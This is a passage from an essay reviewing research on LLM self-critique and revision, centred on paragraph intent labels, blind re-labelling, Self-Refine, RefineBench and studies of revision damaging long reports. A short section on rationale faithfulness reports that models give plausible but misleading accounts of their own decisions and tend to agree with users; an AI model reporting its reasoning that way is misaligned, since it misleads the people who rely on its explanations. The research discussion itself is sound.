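| Future work | 4.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Label not on the list | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

They conclude that models tend to describe their sources and seldom compare them. The table is weak evidence for this conclusion, though many readers of machine-written reports would agree with it.

Some of the labels not on the list just say "comparison" instead of the full name. But counting every unlisted label as a comparison would bring the shares to only 9.7 percent for o3, 5.7 percent for Gemini and 9.1 percent for Claude, which would not close the gap.

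The texts and the labellers also differ. ACL-ARC contains citations from published papers on language processing, whose authors often compare their own results with earlier ones. The models were answering scientific questions from given passages and had no results of their own to compare. Outside annotators labelled the published papers, while each model labelled its own work as it wrote.

The figures for "uses" suggest that the models may have read the labels differently from the annotators. The prompt defines this purpose as using "data, methods, etc." from the cited work, as a research paper does when it runs an experiment with someone else's dataset. The label covers 40 to 56 percent of the models' citations, although I would expect it to be rare in a report that answers a question and runs no experiments. The models probably chose "uses" whenever they took a fact from a source, while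 an annotator might have called many of the same citations "background". If so, the table partly measures how the models understood a definition, and we can't use it to determine how much they really compared.

A fairer test would give people and models the same questions and have one group of labellers label all the answers without knowing who wrote them. Kim and colleagues came closer to this. They collected 1,039 short essays by invited writers in New York Times debates, had five models answer the same questions, and analysed the paragraph structure of both sets of texts. The models moved from supporting a claim to making a proposal in 29.4 percent of cases, compared with 12.3 percent for the human writers. This is some evidence that models organise their texts differently from people, although it comes from opinion essays and concerns proposals, not comparisons.

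Zhao and colleagues have no human figures for comparison at the paragraph level. The models labelled 40 to 52 percent of their paragraphs "exposition". The next most common label was "problem-solution", at 13 to 23 percent, and only 6 to 10 percent were "compare-contrast". The large share of exposition matters for self-critique because almost any paragraph fits that label, so a critic can check only the rationale.

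### Whether a rationale can be trusted

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to a model's output, and plausible if it sounds right, whether or not it is true. For example, a model might explain that a paragraph compares two costs because the reader needs to choose between them. That reason may have shaped the paragraph, or the model may have generated it as a sensible explanation after reading the paragraph.

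Recent work disagrees about how far to trust such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's account of its own decisions is unlikely to come from real introspection. Models can produce coherent but misleading reasons because they lack facts, have absorbed biases or tend to agree with the user. Asking a model for an explanation may also change the decision it is meant to explain. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit this kind of explanation, which would undermine both reassuring and worrying results.

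*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour. For every model tested, the explanations made predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and in the best cases they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among proprietary models, and more reasoning brought little improvement. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that newer models will explain themselves faithfully just because they are more capable.

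These findings are compatible because an explanation can contain useful information about what a model tends to do without describing how it reached a particular decision. Explanations are also of limited help if the best ones correct only a third of the wrong predictions.

The experiments mostly concern tasks with a definite answer, so some of the findings carry over to prose better than others. When a model makes a single decision, such as a classification, a researcher can change the input and see whether the answer changes. Testing whether a rationale reports the "real" purpose of a paragraph is harder, because a paragraph results from hundreds of word choices and may have no single reason behind it.

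A rationale written before the paragraph, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, can shape it. A researcher could measure this influence by changing the tag from "compare-contrast" to "definition" before the model continues. If the paragraph comes out much the same, the tag had little effect. A rationale written after the draft can't have influenced it and can at best repeat a plan that did.

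For revision, though, the critic mainly needs to know whether the rationale is true of the paragraph as it stands, not whether it is faithful in this sense. In the heating report, the rationale for paragraph 4 may be a faithful account of what the model was trying to do, but it is false as a description of the paragraph. Conversely, a model may describe a paragraph correctly even though nothing like that description played a part in writing it, and a critic can still use the description.

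The tendency to produce something plausible does carry over. A model that has just chosen "compare-contrast" tends to write a rationale that fits the label, and may describe a comparison that isn't there. Making it quote the two things being compared before it chooses a label would make this less likely. A simple test would be to delete one side of a comparison from a finished paragraph and ask for a new rationale. If the model still describes both sides, it is relying on the plan or the label rather than the text.

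How a paragraph was written matters for other purposes, such as finding out why a model keeps leaving out the second half of its comparisons. A description of the finished paragraph, even a correct one, doesn't explain the omission.

### Useful to readers

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether the labels and rationales help people read a report. Their 20 participants each had a master's degree or doctorate in computer science. Eight came through personal contacts and twelve through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Each supplied questions they wanted answered and didn't already know the answer to, then read reports by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only some of them saw the intents. Together they rated 349 paragraphs and 416 citations in 71 reports on a scale from 1 to 5.

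| Average rating | With intents | Without intents |
|---|---|---|
| The information helps me decide whether to read this paragraph | 4.47 | 3.84 |
| I know what I would learn from the cited paper | 4.46 | 3.62 |

Both groups preferred the version with intents. For citations, the difference was 0.90 among the personal contacts and 0.54 among the Prolific participants. Participants commented that the intents helped them with difficult material and let them judge quickly whether a citation was central to an argument.

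The study was small, and each person saw only one version, so more generous raters in one group could account for part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also excluded people whose average rating was far from everyone else's, which removes careless participants but may also remove sincere critics. One group saw section titles and first sentences, while the other also saw the intents, so part of the benefit may come from having extra summary of any kind.

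More importantly for self-critique, the participants had no reason to check whether the labels were true. They rated each paragraph's label while the paragraph was collapsed to its first sentence. A label that mentioned a comparison the paragraph did not contain could still get a 5, because it would have helped the reader decide to open the paragraph, and the reader would have discovered the error only after rating the label.

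The question about citations has another problem. The prompt told the model to write rationales that help readers see why a source is cited and what they could learn from reading it. Participants then rated how confident they were that they knew what they would learn. High ratings show that the model followed this instruction convincingly, but readers can be confident and wrong. The study could also have tested accuracy by letting participants open the paragraph or the cited paper afterwards and asking them whether the label was right.

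### Checking labels with a blind reader

The labels can be checked for accuracy without settling what went on inside the model. A second reader, who may be a person or another model, receives the draft without its labels, rationales or plan, chooses a purpose for each paragraph from the same list, and writes a sentence explaining each choice. Someone then compares these answers with the writer's. A match shows that the purpose is at least visible in the text, and any paragraph where the answers differ needs another look.

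The reader should not see the existing labels, because a label is hard to ignore once seen. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) used a check that was not blind. Gemini classified 191 conference position papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified them again with Gemini's answers in its prompt. The two agreed on the type of claim 85 percent of the time. The paper describes this figure as an upper bound because a blind comparison would probably give a lower one. It does not include a blind comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

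Even when a reader labels paragraphs blind, their agreement with Gemini should be compared with a baseline. Gemini labelled 51.5 percent of the paragraphs in the reports of Zhao and colleagues "exposition", so a reader who always chose "exposition" would agree with it more than half the time. A reader who used the eight labels as often as Gemini did, but assigned them at random, would still agree with it on about 31 percent of paragraphs. Against that baseline, raw agreement of 70 percent would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.57. Reporting agreement separately for the rarer labels, such as "compare-contrast", would be more informative because chance matches are less likely for them.

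Some disagreement is noise. In the study of conference papers, Gemini's self-consistency over three runs was 0.90 for the type of claim, so its labels were not completely stable even without a second reader. Repeating the blind reading a few times and acting only on mismatches that persist would filter out some of this noise, but it would take more computation.

The written explanation is as important as the label. A hurried blind reader might call paragraph 4 of the heating report "compare-contrast" because of its opening sentence. The labels would match, and nobody would notice the fault. A reader who also has to say what the paragraph compares, and with what result, will notice that half of the comparison is missing.

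Using a different model as the reader should help, but two models may still make the same mistake, particularly if they come from the same family or share a weakness such as misreading contrasts. Occasional human readings would show how much this helps. The check also treats each paragraph separately, so it would miss the misplaced definition in the heating report.

When the writer and a second reader disagree about a paragraph, the writer may have labelled a sound paragraph poorly, or the second reader may have misunderstood it. Neither mistake is a reason to rewrite the paragraph.

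## Turning labels into criticism

A label describes a paragraph without judging it. To turn a label such as "compare-contrast" into a criticism, a model has to check the label and its rationale against the paragraph's own words, the plan, the other paragraphs, or the question the text should answer, and find a conflict. Each of these checks exposes different faults, but a model may still miss an obvious one. Most research on self-criticism suggests that models are worse at finding their mistakes than at fixing them.

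### What to compare a label with

To see the differences, suppose the heating report has two more faults. The plan included a paragraph on government grants, but the model accidentally left it out. Also, neither the plan nor the draft mentions the purchase price of a heat pump, although the user asked whether to replace a boiler with one.

| Label and rationale compared with | A fault this can expose | A fault it misses |
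|---|---|---|
| The paragraph's own words | Paragraph 4 promises two running costs and gives one | The definition comes after the term it defines |
| The plan | The paragraph on grants is missing | The plan never included the price of a pump |
| The other paragraphs | The definition comes after the term it defines | No paragraph gives the price of a pump |
| The question | No paragraph gives the price of a pump | The definition comes after the term it defines |

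A model that checks the draft one label at a time will miss the absence of a paragraph on grants, because there is nothing to label. It has to check each entry in the plan for a matching paragraph. Even then it will miss the price of the pump, which the plan also leaves out. It can find that omission only by comparing the draft with the user's question. This comparison also reveals paragraphs that fulfill their purpose but don't belong in the report, such as a clear history of refrigeration.

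The model can learn little about order from labels alone, because an evaluation can come before a definition if the definition concerns something else. The rationales are more useful. If one reads "judges the pump by its coefficient of performance" and the next reads "explains what a coefficient of performance is", the two paragraphs are in the wrong order, and the model can see this without rereading them. Two nearly identical rationales suggest repetition. However, a report of 20 paragraphs has 190 pairs to compare. Checking only adjacent paragraphs reduces that to 19, but it would miss a definition on page one that contradicts a recommendation on page six.

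None of these comparisons would catch an invented price for gas, because they don't test whether the report is true.

### What Self-Refine found about specific criticism

Once the model has found a conflict, it still has to write a criticism that leads to a better text. Madaan and colleagues asked their models for feedback that was specific, picking out concrete phrases in the draft, and actionable, proposing a concrete change. To meet both requirements, a model could replace "The comparison could be stronger", which meets neither, with "Paragraph 4 gives the pump's running cost but not the boiler's; work it out from the gas price in the notes". A label with a rationale helps the model write this kind of criticism.

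They tested their loop on seven tasks: replying in a dialogue, reversing the sentiment of a text, inventing acronyms, writing a sentence that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, speeding up code, making code more readable, and solving math problems. The models were GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and each could revise up to four times. Results improved clearly on every task except math. With GPT-4, the share of programs that became faster rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent, and coverage of the concepts rose from 15 to 45 percent.

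The headline average improvement of about 20 points is hard to interpret because it mixes different kinds of score. The largest gain is 49.2 points, for GPT-4's dialogue replies, which went from 25.4 to 74.6. The scores add up to 100 because a judge chose between the first reply and the revised one. The judge preferred the revision about three times in four, which is a good result, but it isn't comparable with a score for making programs faster.

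In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5's did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. The models could evidently correct some wrong answers on a second attempt but often failed to detect them on their own.

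For the intent-aware proposal, the most useful experiment is the one that varied the feedback.

| Score after refinement | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback gave the best results on all three tasks, though its advantage over generic feedback was small on two of them. This is the strongest support in the early work for the idea that labels could help by making criticism more precise, but none of the tasks involves arranging paragraphs.

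Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases in which refinement failed, all from coding and mathematics. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent of them and suggested the wrong repair in 61 percent. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6 percent. A label may help locate the error by drawing attention to the paragraph that doesn't do what it should, but it is less likely to help the model choose a repair. For example, a mismatch in paragraph 4 doesn't show whether to add the boiler's cost, relabel the paragraph or delete it.

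### Weak first drafts and borrowed answers

Within months, other researchers were questioning results like these. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89.0 percent after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell far more, from 75.8 to 38.1 percent. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems seems to have pushed it into choosing one.

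Earlier studies reported large gains on the same tests, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only when it was wrong. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rises from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on the everyday questions. The model can't spoil a right answer, and in a multiple-choice test, a request to revise also reveals that it should pick another option. People writing reports can't use this rule because they have no answer key to show when a draft is wrong.

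Huang and colleagues then tested the concept-coverage task from Self-Refine. The original prompt for the first draft did not clearly require all the concepts, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When they added that requirement to the first prompt, ChatGPT's coverage reached 81.8 percent in a single call, compared with the 67.0 percent that Madaan and colleagues had reported after seven calls. Applying the refinement loop to the better draft lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

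An intent-aware loop could easily repeat this mistake. If the critic's prompt explains that a comparison must cover both sides and the drafting prompt doesn't, any improvement might come just from telling the model what a comparison requires. This is another reason to start any test from the tagged reports of Zhao and colleagues, whose prompt already contains the definitions.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues made this complaint more generally in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey of the field. They called an experiment unrealistic if it relies on information that a real user would lack, such as the right answer, and unfair if the first draft is worse than the model could have produced with the same resources. They classed work on harmful answers as unfair, including Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model criticises and revises its own harmful responses.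 They argued that detecting harm is reasonable to study, but that the first prompt could simply have asked for a harmless answer.

After setting such cases aside, they found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself works for tasks in general. They found that self-correction does succeed when the model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or when answers are much easier to check than to produce. It also succeeds after large-scale training in giving and using feedback, which often took more than 100,000 examples.

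The survey's example of an answer that is easy to check is a list of politicians born in New York, because the model can verify each name separately. The survey describes such decomposable tasks as one of the few groups in which checking is clearly easier than answering, and warns that many real tasks are not like this. Labels might make a report easier to check in parts, since each paragraph gets its own small claim to verify. The links between paragraphs, on which coherence depends, are harder to split into separate checks.

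Neither paper rules out useful self-criticism of prose. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning and accept that models may improve the style or safety of a response, because models judge those qualities more accurately than their own logic. It is unclear whether coherence is more like style or logic, since judging it involves both noticing abrupt transitions, which is a matter of style, and noticing when a recommendation no longer follows from the evidence, which is a matter of logic.

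### Finding a fault and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, studied finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9 percent of cases.

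They then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it replace that step and continue from there. This corrected 18 to 44 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5 to 22 percent, so much of the improvement came from knowing where the mistake was.

These models are old, and current ones would find many more of the mistakes, but the problem persists in newer models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) gave models a student's faulty solution alongside a correct one and asked them to locate the error, which they failed to do. Similarly, a model with a good plan beside its draft can still overlook where the two differ.

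*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to report writing. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields and include law and humanities essays as well as mathematics. Each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets them. The main score is the percentage of answers that meet every requirement. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 34 models over five turns with different amounts of help.

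| Answers meeting every requirement (%) | First draft | Fifth turn, no help | Fifth turn, given the checklist | Fifth turn, told which items it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not reported | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Without help, the models barely improved. The strict score doesn't capture some progress, since an answer that goes from meeting six of ten requirements to meeting nine still counts as a failure. Some essays also improved more than average. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on its own and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

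The results in the last column aren't evidence of judgement, because Lee and colleagues told the model which requirements it had missed and then scored it on those same requirements. They do show that models can follow precise instructions, which matters for step 5 of the loop.

The checklist column is the most relevant to labels. Here the model received the requirements and had to work out which ones its answer failed. Gemini improved from 29.5 to 70.7 percent in one revision. A list of intents with rationales is much like a checklist, since it also sets out what the text has to do. If labels worked half as well as these checklists, the proposal would be a clear success.

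There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain from labels a model writes itself. Lee and colleagues built most of the checklists from reference answers, so the items contain information about good answers that a model writing its own labels wouldn't have. Gemini also saw the checklist only after its first draft, which is the unfairness Huang and colleagues described. It might have scored close to 70 percent on that draft if it had seen the requirements first.

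In a further test, Lee and colleagues told the models about only half of the requirements they had failed. The models fixed those and continued to struggle with the rest. A loop guided by labels may well do the same, repairing the faults that the labels point to and leaving the others, however obvious they are to a reader.

More recently, *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's own written criticism adds to trying again. It tested 13 open-weight models, including the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, with up to ten attempts at each problem. Between attempts, the model received no feedback, feedback it wrote for itself, or feedback from another model acting as its teacher.

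| Problems solved within ten attempts (%) | Retry without feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

The average model gained four to nine points on these tasks by writing its own feedback. On a fourth set, of linguistic puzzles, its score barely changed, and the paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether it rose or fell. With feedback from the best teacher, scores were about 15 to 17 points higher than with plain retrying on the three tasks shown. That figure is somewhat inflated because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

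Even the model that retried without feedback had some outside help. An automatic checker ended the attempt as soon as the answer was right, so a retry always meant that the last answer was wrong, and the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A model revising a report has no such checker, so it would also have to rely on its own criticism to determine when to stop revising.

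Cupiał and colleagues also found that results varied much more with the model receiving the feedback than with the model giving it. A better critic is therefore of limited use to a model that can't act on criticism, so finding faults isn't the whole problem. But the checklist results suggest that strong models already revise well once told what is missing.

### Whether labels can show a model what it missed

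The argument against labels is that the same model writes the paragraph, the label, the rationale and the criticism. If it didn't notice that its comparison was incomplete, the later steps won't reveal the gap. It may label paragraph 4 "compare-contrast", describe a comparison of two costs, find that the label and description match, and move on. Labels make the criticism more specific, but they add no outside information, and the large gains in nearly all of these experiments came from outside information.

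Developers seem to have drawn this conclusion already. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that almost every new system for refining text bases its criticism on an external signal, such as a search result, a program's output or a separate detector. Papers on unaided self-correction had become rare. This shows that developers trust external signals, although many of them work on code and mathematics, where such signals are easy to get.

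But a model can also make a mistake by failing to use information it already has. The user's notes for the heating report included the price of gas, so the model's context contained everything needed to find and repair the missing comparison. A second look can fix this kind of mistake if checking is easier than writing.

The clearest demonstration comes from a logic problem called SAT. The model receives a formula made of many conditions on yes-or-no variables and has to choose values that satisfy all of them. Finding such values can be extremely hard, but checking them only requires going through the conditions one by one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers to such problems with no outside help. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and Mistral Large's from 34.6 to 65.0. On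 average, the review removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong.

On harder-to-check questions, the same procedure did little for some models. In a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues had two stronger models rate how easy each type of problem's answers were to verify, and these ratings correlated with the gain from self-correction (0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). The study left out long-form writing because its standards are less clearly defined. It also did not compare the review with an independent second attempt, so some of the gain may come from trying twice.

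A model can miss a mistake that is visible on the page. A badly sorted list of words contains everything a reader needs to find the mistake, but GPT-4 located it in only 44 percent of Tyen and colleagues' sorting problems. Besides having the information, the model has to ask a question that makes it use that information.

Labels could help here by replacing a general judgement with a search for something specific, which is much more like checking a condition in a SAT problem. A model asked "Is this paragraph good?" can easily answer that everything looks good. The label "compare-contrast" adds no information, but it prompts the model to ask what the paragraph compares and with what result. The same question helps a blind reader notice the missing half of paragraph 4.

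The benefit depends on using a label that a paragraph could fail to fit, and "exposition" fits almost any paragraph. Labels from the plan are safer because the model generated them before writing the paragraph, so it couldn't have fitted them to the paragraph's flaws.

A model can search for a missing cost or an undefined term, but many faults of coherence have no test as clear, such as an argument that comes too early to persuade anyone or six sound paragraphs that together don't answer the question. Finding these faults takes the kind of overall judgement that labels were supposed to replace. I therefore expect labels to help most within paragraphs, somewhat with definitions and repetition, and least with the structure of the whole report.

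Revision can also look successful when it improves something other than the fault it was meant to fix. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Its effect on faithfulness to the original was smaller and less consistent, and the revisions moved the text towards the refining model's own habits instead of correcting the draft's errors. Revising a report could similarly smooth the transitions between paragraphs but leave the paragraphs in the wrong order.

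### How many criticisms would be wrong

Even a fairly good critic raises many false alarms when most of the text is sound. Suppose 4 of a report's 20 paragraphs are faulty, and a check gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time on faulty and sound paragraphs alike. On average, it will flag 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 faulty paragraphs and 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 sound ones, so half of its criticisms will be wrong. It will also miss 0.8 faulty paragraphs on average.

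The result depends heavily on how good the draft is and on how the check makes its mistakes.

| Report of 20 paragraphs | Correct criticisms | False alarms | Share of criticisms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 faulty; check is right 80% of the time | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 1 faulty; same check | 0.8 | 3.8 | 17% |
| 4 faulty; check finds 80% of faults but flags only 5% of sound paragraphs | 3.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
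| 4 faulty; two independent 80% checks must agree | 2.6 | 0.6 | 80% |

The second row gives reason to doubt that the loop will become more useful as models improve. A better writer leaves fewer faults, so if the critic's quality stays the same, more of its objections will be to good paragraphs. The critic has to improve as fast as the writer, mainly by leaving sound paragraphs alone.

Using more comparisons makes this harder. If a model applies four checks to each paragraph, and each check wrongly flags a sound paragraph 20 percent of the time, a sound paragraph has a 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, chance of passing all four. More than nine of the 16 sound paragraphs would receive at least one false criticism. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, so the real number would probably be lower. Tyen and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their puzzles. When models judged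 every step separately and at greater length, they became less accurate on solutions without mistakes, probably because each extra judgement was another chance to flag a correct step.

Requiring two checks to agree, as in the last row, has the opposite effect, but it works this well only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. Two readings by the same model tend to share errors, and a model's bias towards its own text may grow over repeated rounds.

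The harm from a false alarm depends on the revision that follows. If the model rewrites a sound paragraph, the result may also be sound, and only effort is wasted. In the first row of the table, the loop improves the report on balance if a justified revision is more likely to repair a paragraph than a needless one is to damage it. In the second row, false alarms outnumber correct criticisms by almost five to one, so a justified revision would have to be almost five times as likely to repair a paragraph as a needless one is to damage it.

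In the shuffled-objects puzzles, Tyen and colleagues' repair method corrected 43.9 percent of wrong answers but made 6.7 percent of right ones wrong. They calculate that it would raise a model's accuracy to 68.6 percent if it started at 50 percent, but lower it to 92.8 percent if it started at 99 percent. At those rates, the method reduces accuracy once a model is right more than about 87 percent of the time. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for paragraphs, and they would be worth measuring before anyone runs such a loop on reports that are already good.

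Specific criticism is easier to refute, an advantage that Self-Refine's scores don't measure. If the critic wrongly objects that paragraph 4 never gives the pump's running cost, the model can find "10 pence" in the text, dismiss the objection, and leave the paragraph unchanged. It can't dismiss "the comparison could be stronger" in the same way, so it will probably rewrite the paragraph.

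## Revising, repeating and stopping

Once a criticism has passed checking, the model has to fix the problem without damaging the rest of the text. Zhao and colleagues suggested the whole intent-aware loop in one sentence, but nobody seems to have published a test of it, and no later paper appears to build on the suggestion. The available evidence concerns labelled edits, mostly to single sentences, and models that revise the same text several times.

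*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) recommends a method very close to the proposal, a "reverse outline" of a model's draft. The writer notes what each paragraph argues, compares the notes with the intended framework, and asks the model to fill the gaps. This is the proposed loop with a person doing the labelling and comparing, but the guide offers it as practical advice, not as an experimental result. The guide also warns that models write smooth prose that hides disagreements between sources. A model trying to make a report more coherent could therefore hide a real conflict in the evidence.

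*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on edit intentions, helps explain why so little evidence exists. Most studies assign each edit a single intention, usually at the sentence level, and treat the edit in isolation. The survey suggests that future work link edits to the goals of a paragraph or document.

### Giving the model a reason for each edit

Research on labelled edits grew quickly after IteraTeR, a 2022 corpus of revisions to Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and news stories. Du and colleagues found that revision models scored better on automatic measures when they were given the intention behind each edit. Two related systems followed that year. R3 had a person accept or reject a model's edits before the next round, and DElIteraTeR learned to identify which passage to edit, and why, before changing it. The models were far weaker than today's, so these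 results are mainly of historical interest.

Le and colleagues, who recorded students writing papers, came closer to a loop. Their fifteen edit intentions range from generating ideas to fixing visual formatting. They trained a small Llama model on the recorded edits and then let it write by itself. It repeatedly predicted the next intention and made a matching edit, each time starting from the changed text. Its mix of activities became more like a person's, but the quality of its text lagged behind, so a model can evidently imitate how people revise without getting the benefit.

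The most recent comparison is in Liu and Litman's *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026). They gave three open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) a text and the intentions behind a human's edits, and asked them to revise the text. The texts came from IteraTeR and from 660 pairs of essay drafts by pupils in grades four to eight. The scores measure how closely the output matches the human's revision.

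| Average score (range over three models) | IteraTeR sentences | IteraTeR documents | Pupils' essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text left unchanged | 33.6 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Plain prompt with intentions | 35.5–45.3 | 38.5–40.9 | 24.6–35.7 |
| Step-by-step prompt with intentions | 35.3–43.4 | 35.1–36.6 | 19.2–33.9 |
| Model trained on intentions, then on revising | 56.3–61.4 | 45.0–51.9 | 37.2–40.4 |

The step-by-step prompt did worse than the plain one in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but this is weak evidence against the intent-aware loop. The prompt instructed the model to check at each step whether the revision fulfilled its intention, but also not to write the steps down. Since these models do no hidden reasoning before they answer, they had no way to work through the checks.

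The scores are also a poor measure of quality. In one example, the human changed "less than optimal" to "inefficient" and a model changed it to "suboptimal", which is about as clear but doesn't match the human's wording. On the pupils' essays, the unchanged text scored higher than every prompted model's revisions, since the human revisions also kept most of the original wording. Every prompt included the intentions, so the comparison can't show what effect they had.

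The training results come closer to isolating the effect of intentions. Liu and Litman first trained each model to recognise the intention of an edit, then to make edits. This raised the average score in eight of the nine combinations, and by 0.9 points overall, compared with a similar method that skipped the recognition stage. For the one model whose results they broke down by type of edit, the gain was largest for coherence edits, at 3.7 points. However, a cruder method that trained four randomly chosen layers did slightly better on those edits. Coherence edits make up only a tenth of the corpus, so the test set probably has about 35 of them, and each figure comes from a single run.

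A study of essays by learners of English is a better source on coherence itself. In *DECOR*, Zhang, Diaz and colleagues (2024) corrected the grammar of 100 essays and had two experienced teachers compare each sentence with everything before it. The teachers found 446 of 1,352 sentences incoherent. For each one, they chose from seven reasons, such as a missing linking word, an unclear reference or a tangent, and then made the smallest change that would fix it. These reasons play the same role as specific criticisms in the loop.

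Zhang and colleagues then trained two small Llama models to rewrite the incoherent sentences, with and without the reasons. GPT-4 judged whether each rewrite was coherent and made no needless changes. Including the reasons raised the share of acceptable rewrites from 75.1 to 77.5 percent for one model and from 74.6 to 75.6 percent for the other. On a test set of 213 sentences, that is only five more acceptable rewrites for the first model and two more for the second. GPT-4 was not a very reliable judge, since the same setup had scored 69 out of 100 at detecting incoherence.

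In a human comparison of 100 sentences, stated reasons had a clearer and statistically significant advantage, but the judge was one of the paper's lead authors. The results suggest that a stated reason helps a little with sentences, but it is still unclear whether it helps with paragraphs.

The study's test set has only 213 rewrites for 446 incoherent sentences because it leaves out the sentences that the teachers deleted. They apparently thought that more than half weren't worth repairing. A revision loop that tries to make every paragraph match its label could spend several rounds improving one that the report doesn't need, so the revising step should include deletion.

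Researchers have also begun to train models to edit whole documents. *RLDE* (2026) reports better coherence on 350 essays than sentence-by-sentence correctors. But one of its measures is the similarity between neighbouring sentences, and repetition can raise that score.

### What revision breaks in long reports

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how revision affects a whole report, which a sentence-level test can't show. They used five research agents, which search the web and write long, cited reports, including commercial agents from OpenAI and Perplexity as well as open ones. Each question came with an expert's list of what a good report should cover. After writing a first draft, the agent received one of three messages and produced a new version of the whole report.

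| Message to the agent | Requested changes made | Previously covered points that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reflect on your current report and revise it" | none requested | 13% (8.5–20.5%) |
| A request to add or correct one missing point | 90–94% | 31% (23.5–38.6%) |
| A request to change the format | 86–99% | 21% (14.0–27.8%) |

The agents made the changes users asked for but damaged much of what users hadn't mentioned. At these rates, if a report covers 12 of 20 points and the user asks for a thirteenth, the revision adds about 0.9 of a point and weakens 3.7 others. Some of those only go from fully to partly covered, but this is still a poor trade. For four of the five agents, coverage fell on every dataset, even though the request named exactly what was missing.

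Bare self-reflection did less damage, presumably because the agents changed less, but it also helped little, and only one agent's reports covered more afterwards. Perplexity's agent was the worst case. Its presentation scores, which cover clarity and organisation, rose by 2.5 to 6 points, so anyone testing a loop on coherence alone would have counted the revision as an improvement. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 56 to 67 points, and 68 percent of the revised reports had no citations.

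Some of the breakage may be noise. A language model scored the coverage, and any drop in score between two versions counted as breakage, so inconsistent scoring would create some even if the revision did no harm. But random scoring errors wouldn't explain why coverage fell overall. The agents also ran on small or older models such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer ones may cause less breakage.

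The most encouraging result for intent-aware revision came from having GPT-4.1 turn the user's message into a step-by-step edit plan before the agent revised, in order to limit this damage. When the user asked for a missing point, the plan cut breakage from 29.6 to 16.1 percent for OpenAI's agent and from 25.6 to 14.1 percent for DR Tulu, an open agent. With the plan, OpenAI's agent gained 2.2 points of coverage instead of losing 3.7. Having a separate model with web search do the revision lowered breakage further, to about 10 percent.

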